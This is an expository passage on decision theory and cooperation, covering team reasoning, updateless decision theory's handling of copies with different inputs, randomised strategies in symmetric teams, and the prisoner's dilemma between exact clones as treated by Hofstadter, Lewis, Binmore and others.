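With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a team reasoner who values the total should cooperate even if she is certain that the other player will defect, because the total is then 5 instead of 2, although she gets nothing herself. This troubles Robert Sugden, who thinks people should reason as a team only when they have assurance that others will too. Agents who really share the total as their goal don't have this worry, because they don't care who receives the 5.

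### What people do in Hi-Lo

People find Hi-Lo easy. Gold and Sugden report that an overwhelming majority choose High even when the two options have neutral labels and differ only in their payoffs. Colman and colleagues put the figure at almost 100%, citing work by Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. By comparison, 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate in anonymous one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played for money.

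These choices alone do not show that people reason as a team. A player who assumes that the other picks at random will also choose High, because High is then worth 1 on average and Low is worth ½. A player who expects the other to reason that way will choose High as well. Economists call this explanation cognitive hierarchy theory, and it assumes that people think only a few steps ahead of each other.

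Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two explanations in one-shot coordination games. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, then devised new games in which team reasoners would choose differently from players who expect others to choose at random. The results did not fit the assumption that players expect this.

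Colman and colleagues ran a stricter test, using games with only one Nash equilibrium but another outcome that paid both players more. In the first experiment, 81 people, mostly students, chose among five options in lifelike stories and were paid according to one game picked at random. The second used abstract games with three options. Most players preferred the choices that were best for the pair, although under orthodox game theory rational players should choose the equilibrium. So people sometimes aim at a joint result even when a best reply would pay them more.

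### The reason to join a team

Bacharach thought that identifying with a group is a psychological process, like seeing a drawing as a duck rather than a rabbit, so nobody chooses it for a reason. Sugden thinks people may choose to identify with a group, but that rationality does not require them to.

The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped to justify joining a team by pointing out that an individual can see that her group could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could achieve alone. Gold and Colman reply that Hurley judges the group by the individual's goals without explaining why those goals should come first. They suspect that any successful argument for joining a team will come from morality and not from instrumental rationality, which concerns only the best means to a given end.

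The objection matters less when agents share a utility function, because the individual and the group then have the same goal. But a team reasoner still needs enough others to reason as she does, and Hayward's "altruist's dilemma" shows how hard it can be to count on that.

Hayward's main character, Henry, is a graduate who wants only to make the world better. He could campaign for political reform or earn money and give it to charity. An effective altruism organisation advises him to give to charity, on the grounds that too few people will join the campaign for it to succeed. Henry then notices that many graduates like him are receiving the same advice. If they all campaigned instead, the campaign would probably succeed and do more good than all their donations.

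To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten such graduates, the reform is worth 100 units of good but needs all ten of them, and anyone who gives to charity instead does 1 unit of good. If Henry treats each of the other nine as equally likely to choose either option, the chance that they all campaign is 1 in 512. Campaigning is then worth about 0.2 units in expectation and giving is worth 1, so he gives. The others reason in the same way, and together they produce 10 units instead of 100. Assuming even odds, which led Whiff and Poof to the better outcome, therefore leads to the worse one here.

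If they all used team reasoning, they would all campaign. But if Henry campaigns because that is best for the group and the others don't reason the same way, he achieves nothing and loses the 1 unit he could have given. Whether he should use team reasoning depends on whether the others will, so he still faces the original problem.

Parfit would advise going by the evidence about what others will do. He accepted that people would sometimes do better by ignoring that evidence, but thought they would more often do worse. Hayward is less willing to treat other people's choices as fixed facts, because the others are also asking what they have reason to do. He concludes that altruists have both individual and collective reasons, and that these can conflict. As a remedy, he proposes organisations, a sense of solidarity and penalties for free-riding, which can make people cooperate by default. Once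 Henry can predict that his peers will campaign, he has both kinds of reason to join them.

### Goals that almost match

So far the agents have wanted exactly the same thing. A small difference between their goals can ruin the result, even when both care almost entirely about a common aim.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the overall quality equals that of the worse part. Each agent's utility is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good.

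| Quality both choose | Utility for each | Utility for an agent that drops one step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | – |

At every level above 0, an agent gains by going one step below the other. It loses 1 in overall quality but gains 2 by getting the whole bonus instead of half. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which leaves each with 2 instead of 9. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own utility would also end up there.

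An agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus is larger than the quality lost in one step. The bonus can therefore be arbitrarily small relative to the top quality of 7, if the steps are small enough. With steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.04 has the same effect as the bonus of 4.

The bonus always totals 4, whoever gets it, so it wouldn't affect the agents' choices if both valued the sum of their utilities. Neither could then do better than to choose 7. They disagree only about who gets the bonus, and that is enough to bring the quality down to 0.

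Conitzer and Oesterheld give another example, in which a large shared goal is not quite enough to prevent a prisoner's dilemma. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and, we can assume, puts no value on the other town's streets. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000.

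### Different beliefs and uncertain goals

Agents can also want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Suppose the two hospital trustees must choose between a safe investment that will earn 5 and a risky one that will earn 10 or nothing. One thinks the risky investment has an 80% chance of success, so he expects it to earn 8. The other thinks the chance is 30%, so he expects it to earn 3. If the first trustee hands over control of the money, his colleague will choose the safe investment, and the hospital will earn 5 instead of the 8 he expects from the risky one. He may be tempted to hide bad news about the risky investment, because he thinks his colleague would give it too much weight. The earlier argument for honesty and giving up resources depends on each agent trusting the other's judgement.

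Agents' beliefs about each other can do as much damage. Suppose Whiff thinks there is a 50% chance that Poof will push, and Poof thinks there is a 30% chance that Whiff will. Whiff's estimate is above the 3/8 threshold for pushing and Poof's is below it, so only Whiff pushes and they get 0, which is worse than if neither had pushed. Agents can also make the same mistake about each other. Parfit imagined a convincing joker who tells each of two players that the other will go for the second-best outcome. Both believe this and respond sensibly, so they get the second-best outcome, which Parfit blamed on the joker rather than the theory.

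An agent may also be wrong about what the other wants, and how much this matters depends on its own goal. An agent who values the total payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma can safely cooperate with a selfish stranger, because the stranger's gains count towards the total. But a trustee who cares only about the hospital gains nothing from money a stranger keeps. Suppose he can either give the hospital 10 units himself or hand them to someone who says that she shares his goal and can turn them into 12 for the hospital. If she is lying, the hospital gets nothing, so handing them over is worth it only if he is more than 5/6 sure that she is honest.

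Her promise gives him as little information as the selfish hunter's promise to go for the stag, because someone who wanted the money for herself would say the same thing.

Software agents might be able to inspect each other instead. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss programs that can read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The simplest cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But any difference in the code makes it defect, and the two charitable funds might well need different code for their different causes. The comparison also doesn't reveal a program's goal. It would accept two copies that each seek money for their own wallet and reject two differently written programs that both work for the same hospital.

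## How can identical agents act differently when they need to?

Two people searching two valleys for a lost child should split up. Strangers who each pick a valley at random will split up half the time. Perfect copies who reason in the same way from the same information never will, because if one concludes that it should search the north valley, so does the other. The link between their choices, which prevents one copy from exploiting the other in a prisoner's dilemma, here prevents them from covering both valleys.

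### Two numbered copies

In February 2010, Wei Dai published a problem of this kind that his own theory could not solve. Someone has copied you and numbered the two copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The copies always receive equal amounts, so it makes no difference whether they are selfish.

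Two people would probably try "1 takes A, 2 takes B" and often succeed. Dai wanted to know whether an algorithm could find this solution just by considering how its choice is linked to its copy's.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* introduced the original version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT1. When a UDT1 agent receives an input, it works out what would follow if its code returned each possible output, then picks the output with the best consequences. If two copies run the same code S and receive the inputs 1 and 2, their choices are S(1) and S(2). Before copy 1 can evaluate option A, it has to decide what S(1) = A implies about S(2).

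- **The copies match.** Suppose that if copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes A too. Nothing distinguishes the two options, so the same must hold for B. Both options look worthless, so copy 1 has no reason to prefer either.
- **The copies differ.** Suppose instead that copy 2 always takes whichever option copy 1 leaves. Both options look worth $10, so again copy 1 has no preference.
- **The choices are unconnected.** If copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B whatever copy 1 does, both options look worth $5.

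Each assumption leads to a tie, so Copy 1 might as well take A, because it comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

A UDT1 agent can win with the right beliefs. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both beliefs are correct. But the opposite beliefs would also be correct if the copies held them, and UDT1 has no way to choose between the two pairs. If a programmer builds in one pair, the programmer has solved the problem for the agent.

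In Dai's solution, UDT1.1, the agent at first ignores its input and compares complete plans, or mappings, each of which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four possible plans.

| Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two plans tie, and the agent takes whichever comes first on its list. Both copies have the same list, so both settle on "A for 1, B for 2". Each copy looks up its own number only after settling on this plan, and then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

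Both versions need a tie-breaking rule, which the copies share. UDT1 copies use it to choose between A and B, so they pick the same option. In UDT1.1, the copies instead use it to choose between plans, so they pick the same plan, which assigns them different options.

Agents with different code may not use the same tie-breaking rule. Suppose one agent is labeled with a spade and the other with a club, and each program gives A to whichever symbol comes first on its own list. If the lists are in opposite orders, the agent with the spade may give A to spades while the agent with the club gives A to clubs, so both choose A.

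### The two versions in symbols

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. The agent cares about how certain programs run. Dai's problem has just one program, which runs both copies and pays them. Let *E* be a complete history of how the programs might run and *U*(*E*) its utility. A function *M*, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of each history.

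A UDT1 agent with input *X* calculates, for each output *Y*,

EU_X(*Y*) = Σ_E *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*. It then returns the output with the highest value.

A UDT1.1 agent calculates, for each mapping *f* from inputs to outputs,

EU(*f*) = Σ_E *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*).

It finds the best mapping, *f\**, and returns *f\**(*X*) when it receives *X*.

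The input *X* does not appear in the second formula, so copies with different inputs do the same calculation. UDT1 needs *M* to estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A, but UDT1.1 does not, because the mapping already specifies both choices. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how an agent would compute *M*, which Dai regards as an open problem.

UDT1.1 also takes an enormous amount of computation to run. The number of mappings is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs, and an agent that acts repeatedly can have a different input for every history of observations. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 account of the theory's development, points out that the running time of a simple search is therefore doubly exponential in the number of steps. With two possible observations, two actions and only ten steps, an agent may have to act after any of 1,023 histories. That gives it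 2^1023 plans to compare, a number with 308 digits.

### Is UDT1.1 only a way of breaking ties?

Someone raised this question in the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, and the answer was a version of Dai's problem without a tie. Suppose, for example, that each copy gets $10 if copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B, but only $8 if they do the reverse. A UDT1.1 agent picks the $10 plan. A UDT1 agent that acts only on what it can prove still can't choose, because it can't prove anything about the payoff from S(1) = A alone.

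A UDT1 agent that relies on probabilities may do better. If it assumes that the copies will choose differently, copy 1 expects $10 from A and $8 from B, copy 2 expects the reverse, and they get the $10. If it assumes that they will make the same choice, each copy still expects nothing from either option. So UDT1 can succeed here, but only with an assumption that is not part of the theory, about how the copies' choices are related.

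UDT1 doesn't have this problem when the copies receive the same input and need to match. In Hi-Lo, for example, a copy that chooses High can infer that the other does too. The problem arises because the copies have different inputs, and a single agent can face it too if its inputs differ over time. Suppose you wake up with amnesia on two consecutive days, once in a red room and once in a blue one, and win $100 if you press different buttons on the two days. You need to reach the same plan both times, such as "A in red, B in blue".

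*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* also argues that agents with a shared utility function can use this approach without being copies. The best joint plan is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent gains by departing from it alone. A commenter pointed out that this may justify assuming the others will follow the plan, but the assumption is still needed. If the others are doing something else, following the plan may be a mistake, as it was for Whiff when Poof didn't press his button.

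### Copies without labels

Without the numbers, both copies have the same code and the same input, so every mapping gives them the same output and they can differ only by chance. If each copy independently chooses A with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = ½, where they differ half the time and each copy gets $5 on average.

The coins must be independent. Many programs produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, so two copies with the same starting value will get the same numbers.

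Copies with independent coins can do much better if they can also exchange messages. A commenter on *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* described a method from distributed computing, the study of how separate processors work together:

1. Each copy tosses a coin *n* times and reads the results as a binary number.
2. The copies send each other their numbers.
3. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one chooses A and the other chooses B.
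4. If the numbers are equal, each copy tosses once more and chooses by that toss.

The numbers are equal with probability 1/2^*n*, so the copies differ with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*n*. With ten tosses, that is more than 99.9%. In effect, the tosses decide which copy is "1" and which is "2".

In Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, published in *Scientific American* in 1983, a trillionaire makes an offer to 20 people who cannot communicate with each other. If exactly one of them sends a telegram by noon the next day, that person will receive a billion dollars. If nobody sends one, or several people do, nobody gets anything.

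Hofstadter called players superrational if they expect equally good reasoners in the same position to reach the same answer as they do. Here, "send" and "don't send" both fail if everyone follows them, so the answer has to be a probability *p* of sending. The chance that exactly one player sends is

20*p*(1 − *p*)^19,

which is highest at *p* = 1/20. Each player should therefore roll a 20-sided die and send a telegram only on a 1. The plan succeeds with probability 0.95^19, or about 38%. About 36% of the time nobody sends a telegram, and about 26% of the time several people do. If the players had numbers, "player 1 sends" would succeed every time.

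A selfish player who expects the other 19 to roll their dice, and who treats their choices as fixed, would rather send a telegram without rolling, since that gives her a 38% chance of a billion dollars. If everyone reasons like this, nobody wins. *Scientific American* ran a related lottery with a prize of a million dollars divided by the number of entries. Readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. Several entered a googolplex times, which reduced the prize to a tiny fraction of a cent.

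### A shared goal that needs two roles

The standard prisoner's dilemma also becomes a game in which copies need to differ if the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 10 and both players value the sum of the payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6 | 10 |
| **Row defects** | 10 | 2 |

Copies without labels get 6 if they always cooperate and 2 if they always defect. If each cooperates with probability *p*, the expected sum is

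6*p*² + 20*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + 16*p* − 12*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is about 7.33. With labels, the copies can agree that copy 1 cooperates and copy 2 defects, which gives them 10. So randomising gains them about 1.33 over always cooperating, and labels add about 2.67 more.

Neither copy can improve on 7.33 by changing its own strategy. If the other cooperates with probability 2/3, cooperating gives 6 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 ≈ 7.33, and defecting gives 10 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 7.33. Likewise, a Platonia player who only wants someone to get the billion can't improve the odds by deviating alone. If the other 19 roll their dice, the chance of success is 38% whether or not the last player sends a telegram.

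Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that this holds in general. Their theorem has three conditions:

- All players receive the same payoff in every outcome.
- Players who can swap places without affecting the payoffs use the same strategy, which may involve chance.
- The strategy is a local optimum, meaning that those players cannot raise the expected payoff by all making the same small change to their probabilities.

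The result is then a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy, even by a large amount.

The proof starts from the assumption that one player could gain by switching to some action. Every player in the same position then switches to it with a small probability. As that probability shrinks, exactly one player switching becomes far more likely than several switching. A lone switch is a gain by assumption, so a small enough joint change is also a gain, and the original strategy was not a local optimum after all.

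In the table above, the players' payoffs sum to 6 if both always cooperate, and the sum would rise by 4 if exactly one defected. If each instead defects independently with probability 0.01, the chance that exactly one defects is 0.0198, which adds about 0.079 to the expected sum. The chance that both defect is 0.0001, which subtracts 0.0004. The expected sum rises to about 6.079, so always cooperating is not a local optimum.

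A strategy can be an equilibrium without being the best one the agents could share. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that must each decide whether to serve people going home or people going to work. If each group needs both taxis, tossing a coin is an equilibrium, since neither taxi can do better while the other tosses one. But it is the worst strategy they could share. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* reports a similar pattern for a single agent's policies. The best policy always passes a test based on causal decision theory, but so do some worse ones.

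The theorem still holds approximately if the payoffs are not quite equal. If each payoff changes by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching alone. But this limits only the gain from a single switch, and players can take many small gains in turn, as the two agents who undercut each other's quality did.

### When a random strategy is unstable

The theorem covers only changes by a single player. Suppose one copy in the example starts cooperating with probability 0.7 instead of 2/3. The other copy gets 7.6 by defecting and 7.2 by cooperating, so it should always defect. If only one copy reacts this way, the sum rises. If both copies drift to 0.7 and react, they both defect and get 2.

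Emmons and colleagues proved that this is typical. A symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes if and only if it involves no randomising, except in certain degenerate games, such as those where the choice between the randomised actions makes no difference. They also generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched for the best symmetric strategy in each. When the payoffs were random, that strategy involved randomising, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on their size. It never involved randomising in games designed so that the best outcome has everyone choosing the same action.

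Copies sometimes do better if they don't try to act differently. In another example, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They get 1 if all choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chooses *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only about 39% of the time, so they should all choose *a* instead, which is also a stable strategy.

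Labels can also help even if they don't distinguish every agent. Four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own butler and the two next to it. Each corner scores 2 points if its guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can't get drink. If all four butlers must use the same strategy, their best option is to each hold drink with probability about 0.59, for an expected total of about 6.6. If each butler knows only which diagonal it is on, the pair on one diagonal can hold food and the pair on the other can hold drink, which scores the maximum of 8.

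### The identifiability problem

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* uses two games with pennies to question superrationality. In one, you and a perfect copy each say "heads" or "tails" and get 1 unit each if you say the same thing. You can be sure of winning by picking heads because it comes first in the alphabet. In the other, you get 1 unit each if you say different things. The best you can do is toss a coin and win half the time, and if your coin always lands the same way as your copy's, you can't win at all.

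Yet the second game is the first with the names of one player's options swapped. Renaming options doesn't matter in classical game theory, but here it determines whether superrational players are certain to succeed or have at best an even chance. The post concludes that reasoning about copies will not lead to a tidy general theory of games, since it is less tidy than the classical theory even in these simple symmetric cases.

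One reply was that players can normally see which player they are, so player 1 can say heads and player 2 tails. The post's author answered that twins who see different player numbers no longer have to choose alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. This is a fair objection to arguing for cooperation only on the grounds that identical agents with identical inputs must make the same choice.

The same commenter suggested looking for signals in the environment. A traffic light, for example, lets identical drivers act differently by showing green to one and red to the other. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring their signal. Reading entrails might once have served the same purpose. But the signal has to affect the two players differently, and perfect copies in identical rooms don't have one that does.

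The commenter who knew distributed computing argued that the games were never the same. In that field, getting identical processors to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems, and a system that can solve one may not be able to solve the other. The author replied that messages are useless to perfect copies because each already knows what the other will send. That is true if their coin flips also match. If the flips are independent, neither copy can predict the other's random number, so they can exchange numbers and use the difference to act differently.

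The distributed-computing reply seems the best of these. The two penny games are the same only if we ignore the link between the players, which a payoff table leaves out. Linked choices win the matching game and lose the other. But the post does show that a theory of cooperation between copies needs a way to tell which of the other player's options counts as "the same" as mine, which a payoff table does not provide. For exact copies, the shared code determines this. Agents of different designs may not even describe their options in the same terms.

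## Should you cooperate with an exact copy whose interests rival yours?

Alice and Bob, the clones who each want money in their own wallet, are about to play the standard prisoner's dilemma once, in separate rooms. Neither cares what happens to the other, and each knows the other will reason through the same steps from the same information. Robert Nozick described a dilemma between twins in his paper on Newcomb's problem. Philosophers still disagree about what Alice should do.

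### Symmetry and dominance

Alice might argue from symmetry:

1. Bob and I decide in the same way from the same information, so we will make the same move.
2. Only two outcomes can therefore occur: we both cooperate or we both defect.
3. I get 3 if we both cooperate and 1 if we both defect.
4. So I should cooperate.

Or she might argue from dominance:

1. Nothing I do now can affect Bob's move.
2. If he cooperates, I get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.
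3. If he defects, I get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. So I do better by defecting whatever he does, and I should defect.

The lines before the conclusions of the two arguments can all be true at once, and a causal decision theorist can accept them all. The dispute is about which comparison Alice should base her choice on. To get from line 3 to line 4 of the symmetry argument, she has to assume that she should compare the outcomes that can really occur. In the dominance argument, she has to assume that she should compare her moves while holding Bob's fixed.

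### Hofstadter's letter

Hofstadter (1985) reprinted a June 1983 column in *Metamagical Themas* in which he defended the symmetry argument for people who are rational but not copies of each other. He had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D once, as their move against all nineteen others. With the standard payoffs in dollars, each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

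Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the right answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. The players should therefore compare the $57 each gets if all cooperate with the $19 each gets if all defect, and cooperate. He applied the same "superrational" reasoning to the Platonia dilemma, where players do best to randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, letting them randomise doesn't change the answer. If two players each cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = 1.

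Hofstadter denied that this involved telepathy or influence on the past. Suppose the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. He compared these to envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. If you first get 49 and then correct it to 39, you change your mind about what numbers were in the envelopes all along, but you don't imagine that the numbers have changed.

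Fourteen of the twenty friends defected. One of them, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate. He calculated that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating. He had used his own mind as evidence about what the others would do, but when he chose, he treated their moves as already settled.

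The weak point in Hofstadter's argument is that shared rationality doesn't determine which answer is rational. If the dominance argument is correct, all rational players will defect and get $19 each, which is consistent with his premise that they will agree. A player who imagines reasoning badly also has no reason to imagine that the others would reason badly too. Alice does have a reason, because Bob is her exact copy and would make the same mistakes. The symmetry argument is therefore stronger for exact copies than for players who only share their rationality.

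### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that anyone who has an opinion about Newcomb's problem already has one about Alice and Bob. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the money is defecting. He turned Newcomb's problem into it as follows:

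1. In Newcomb's problem, I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave the thousand.
2. The prediction need not come first. All that matters is that I can't affect it.
3. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process that could be used to predict my choice.
4. One such process is to put a replica of me in the same situation and see whether it takes its thousand.
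5. The other prisoner is a replica of me in the same situation, though perhaps a poor one.

Even a poor replica will do. Let *a* be the probability that we match if I leave the thousand, and *b* the probability that we match if I take it. By evidential reasoning, leaving it is worth 1,000,000*a*, and taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *b*). Leaving it is better if *a* + *b* is more than 1.001, which means that the average of the two probabilities has to be above 0.5005. (The standard table is slightly different, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, where Lewis's prisoners always gain the same thousand. The conflict between the two arguments is the same.)

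Lewis thought that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who is similar enough. Lewis himself would take both boxes, so he would also defect, however certain he was that his partner would choose as he did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly. Bermúdez argues, roughly, that a prisoner who is sure of being matched no longer sees four possible outcomes, and so isn't in a prisoner's dilemma as far as he can tell. Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against Bermúdez in *There are replicas and replicas*. Lewis's low threshold is also a partial answer, because at a reliability of 0.51 the mixed outcomes are almost as likely as the matched ones, yet the two ways of reasoning already conflict.

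### What each theory holds fixed

Under all three theories, Alice should weigh each outcome by how likely it would be if she made a given move. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the theories differ in what this "if" means.

A causal agent imagines changing its own act and that act's effects, while holding everything else fixed. Alice's move doesn't affect Bob's, so he cooperates with the same probability *p* whichever move she considers. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is at least 1. If Alice realises that Bob will follow the same reasoning, *p* drops to about zero, so cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1.

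An evidential agent instead treats its own act as evidence and updates all its beliefs on it, holding fixed only what it already knows. Given that Alice cooperates, Bob certainly cooperates, so cooperating is worth 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. Given that she defects, he certainly defects, so defecting is worth 0 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 1.

A functional agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output, along with changes to everything that depends on that output. Alice's and Bob's moves both depend on it, so cooperating is again worth 3 and defecting 1. Alice holds everything else fixed, even if it is correlated with her move.

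| | What changes with Alice's imagined move | What happens to Bob's move | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Her act and its effects | Stays the same | 3*p* | 1 + 4*p* |
| **Evidential** | All beliefs that her act bears on | Changes, because hers is evidence of it | 3 | 1 |
| **Functional** | The procedure's output and what depends on it | Changes, because the same output produces it | 3 | 1 |

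The evidential calculation gives no value for defecting if Alice is already certain that she will cooperate, because the usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability that she defects, which is then zero. Evidential theorists can reply that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do.

Evidential and functional agents choose differently when the link between the players' moves is only a correlation. Suppose Alice plays against a machine instead of Bob. A laboratory has tested her for a gene that inclines people to defect, and the machine defects if she has the gene and cooperates if she doesn't. Nearly all carriers defect and nearly all other people cooperate. An evidential agent in Alice's place cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that she lacks the gene and so that the machine will cooperate. A functional agent defects, because the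 machine neither runs her procedure nor models it, so a different output from her procedure wouldn't change the machine's move.

This is a version of the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to show how the theories differ. In it, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. They say a functional agent smokes and an evidential agent refrains. Some evidential theorists deny that an evidential agent has to refrain. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices her urge to smoke already has the evidence, so smoking would give her no further evidence. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this defence also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If Lewis is right, an evidential agent who relies on it may also have to defect against her copy.

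The idea also appears in research on learning agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AI agents that reason evidentially and regard themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent cooperates with an identical copy because it recognises that the copy will make the same decision. The paper also cites the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached a related conclusion by allowing causal links between agents' decision processes.

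### Could Alice be the copy?

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends causal decision theory and concludes that people should take only one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem. He argues that they have no reason to leave the thousand behind if the predictor is realistic, meaning fairly accurate because people's choices follow statistical patterns. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma resembles an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem and that a selfish player should defect.

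Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor is different because she could succeed only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulation is conscious too and can't tell that it is a simulation. Anyone deciding about the boxes might therefore be the simulation, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the chance of being the simulation is one half. Taking one box then has an even chance of causing the real participant to get a million and an even chance of costing the participant a thousand, so causal decision theory now favours taking one box.

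The same reasoning doesn't give Alice a reason to cooperate, even if she doesn't know whether she is the original or the copy. The simulated participant's choice puts money in a box that the real participant will open, which matters to a chooser who wants the real participant to be rich. Alice's cooperation only gives money to the other clone. Whichever clone she is, defecting causes her to end up with more money, so a selfish causal agent still defects when it is unsure which copy it is.

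### Binmore's mother

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) compares it to his mother asking, when he misbehaved as a child, what would happen if everybody behaved like that. His silent reply was "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behaviour wouldn't affect anyone else's, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. He thinks Kant made the same mistake as his mother when he told people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws.

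In Binmore's view, rational players in the prisoner's dilemma do make the same move, but only because each has separately found that defecting is best. Their agreement results from that reasoning and doesn't limit what either player could have done. This is a good answer to Hofstadter, and it also applies to the essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which rules out one player cooperating while the other defects if both are self-interested, rational enough, and know this about each other.

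This argument is less convincing against Alice, because she is reasoning from specific evidence about one other agent, not asking what would happen if everybody did as she does. Her evidence holds even if both agents reason badly. Lewis noted that partners may be alike because they share the same kinds of irrationality. The young Binmore had no reason to think that other children's behaviour was correlated with his own. He would have had a reason if he had been one of two exact copies in identical nurseries, though a causal theorist would still tell him to ignore it.

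### If only matched outcomes can occur, is there a choice?

Another objection is that the second line of the symmetry argument removes the choice that the argument is supposed to guide. If Alice can't make a different move from Bob, she may not seem to be playing a prisoner's dilemma, or even choosing at all.

However, the table lists what the players would be paid for every pair of moves, including pairs that can't occur. The bank would pay Alice 5 and Bob nothing if she defected and he cooperated. The dominance argument needs those entries too. To show that defecting is better when Bob cooperates, Alice has to compare the 3 she would get by cooperating with the 5 she would get by defecting, which can't occur. So the complaint is as much a problem for the causal theorist, who must say what would happen if Alice alone acted differently.

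Lewis answered that when we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we normally hold the past fixed and change only the act and what follows from it. On this reading, "if Alice defected, Bob would still cooperate" can be true even though the two will certainly make the same choice. The reading is sensible, but evidential and functional decision theorists deny that sentences like this should guide Alice's choice.

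Hofstadter was happy to give up the word "choose" in cases like Alice's. Schoolchildren, he said, don't choose the answer to a division problem; they work it out. On the compatibilist view, a choice can be free even if earlier causes determine it, so Alice and Bob still choose. Each considers both moves, compares them and acts on the result. If determinism did rule out choice, neither would have anything to decide, and the dominance argument would be as pointless as the symmetry argument.

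### A red room and a blue room

Suppose that Alice's room is red, Bob's is blue, and each knows both colours. A procedure could easily defect in red rooms and cooperate in blue ones, so the first line of the symmetry argument is no longer certain, as noted in the post on the penny games.

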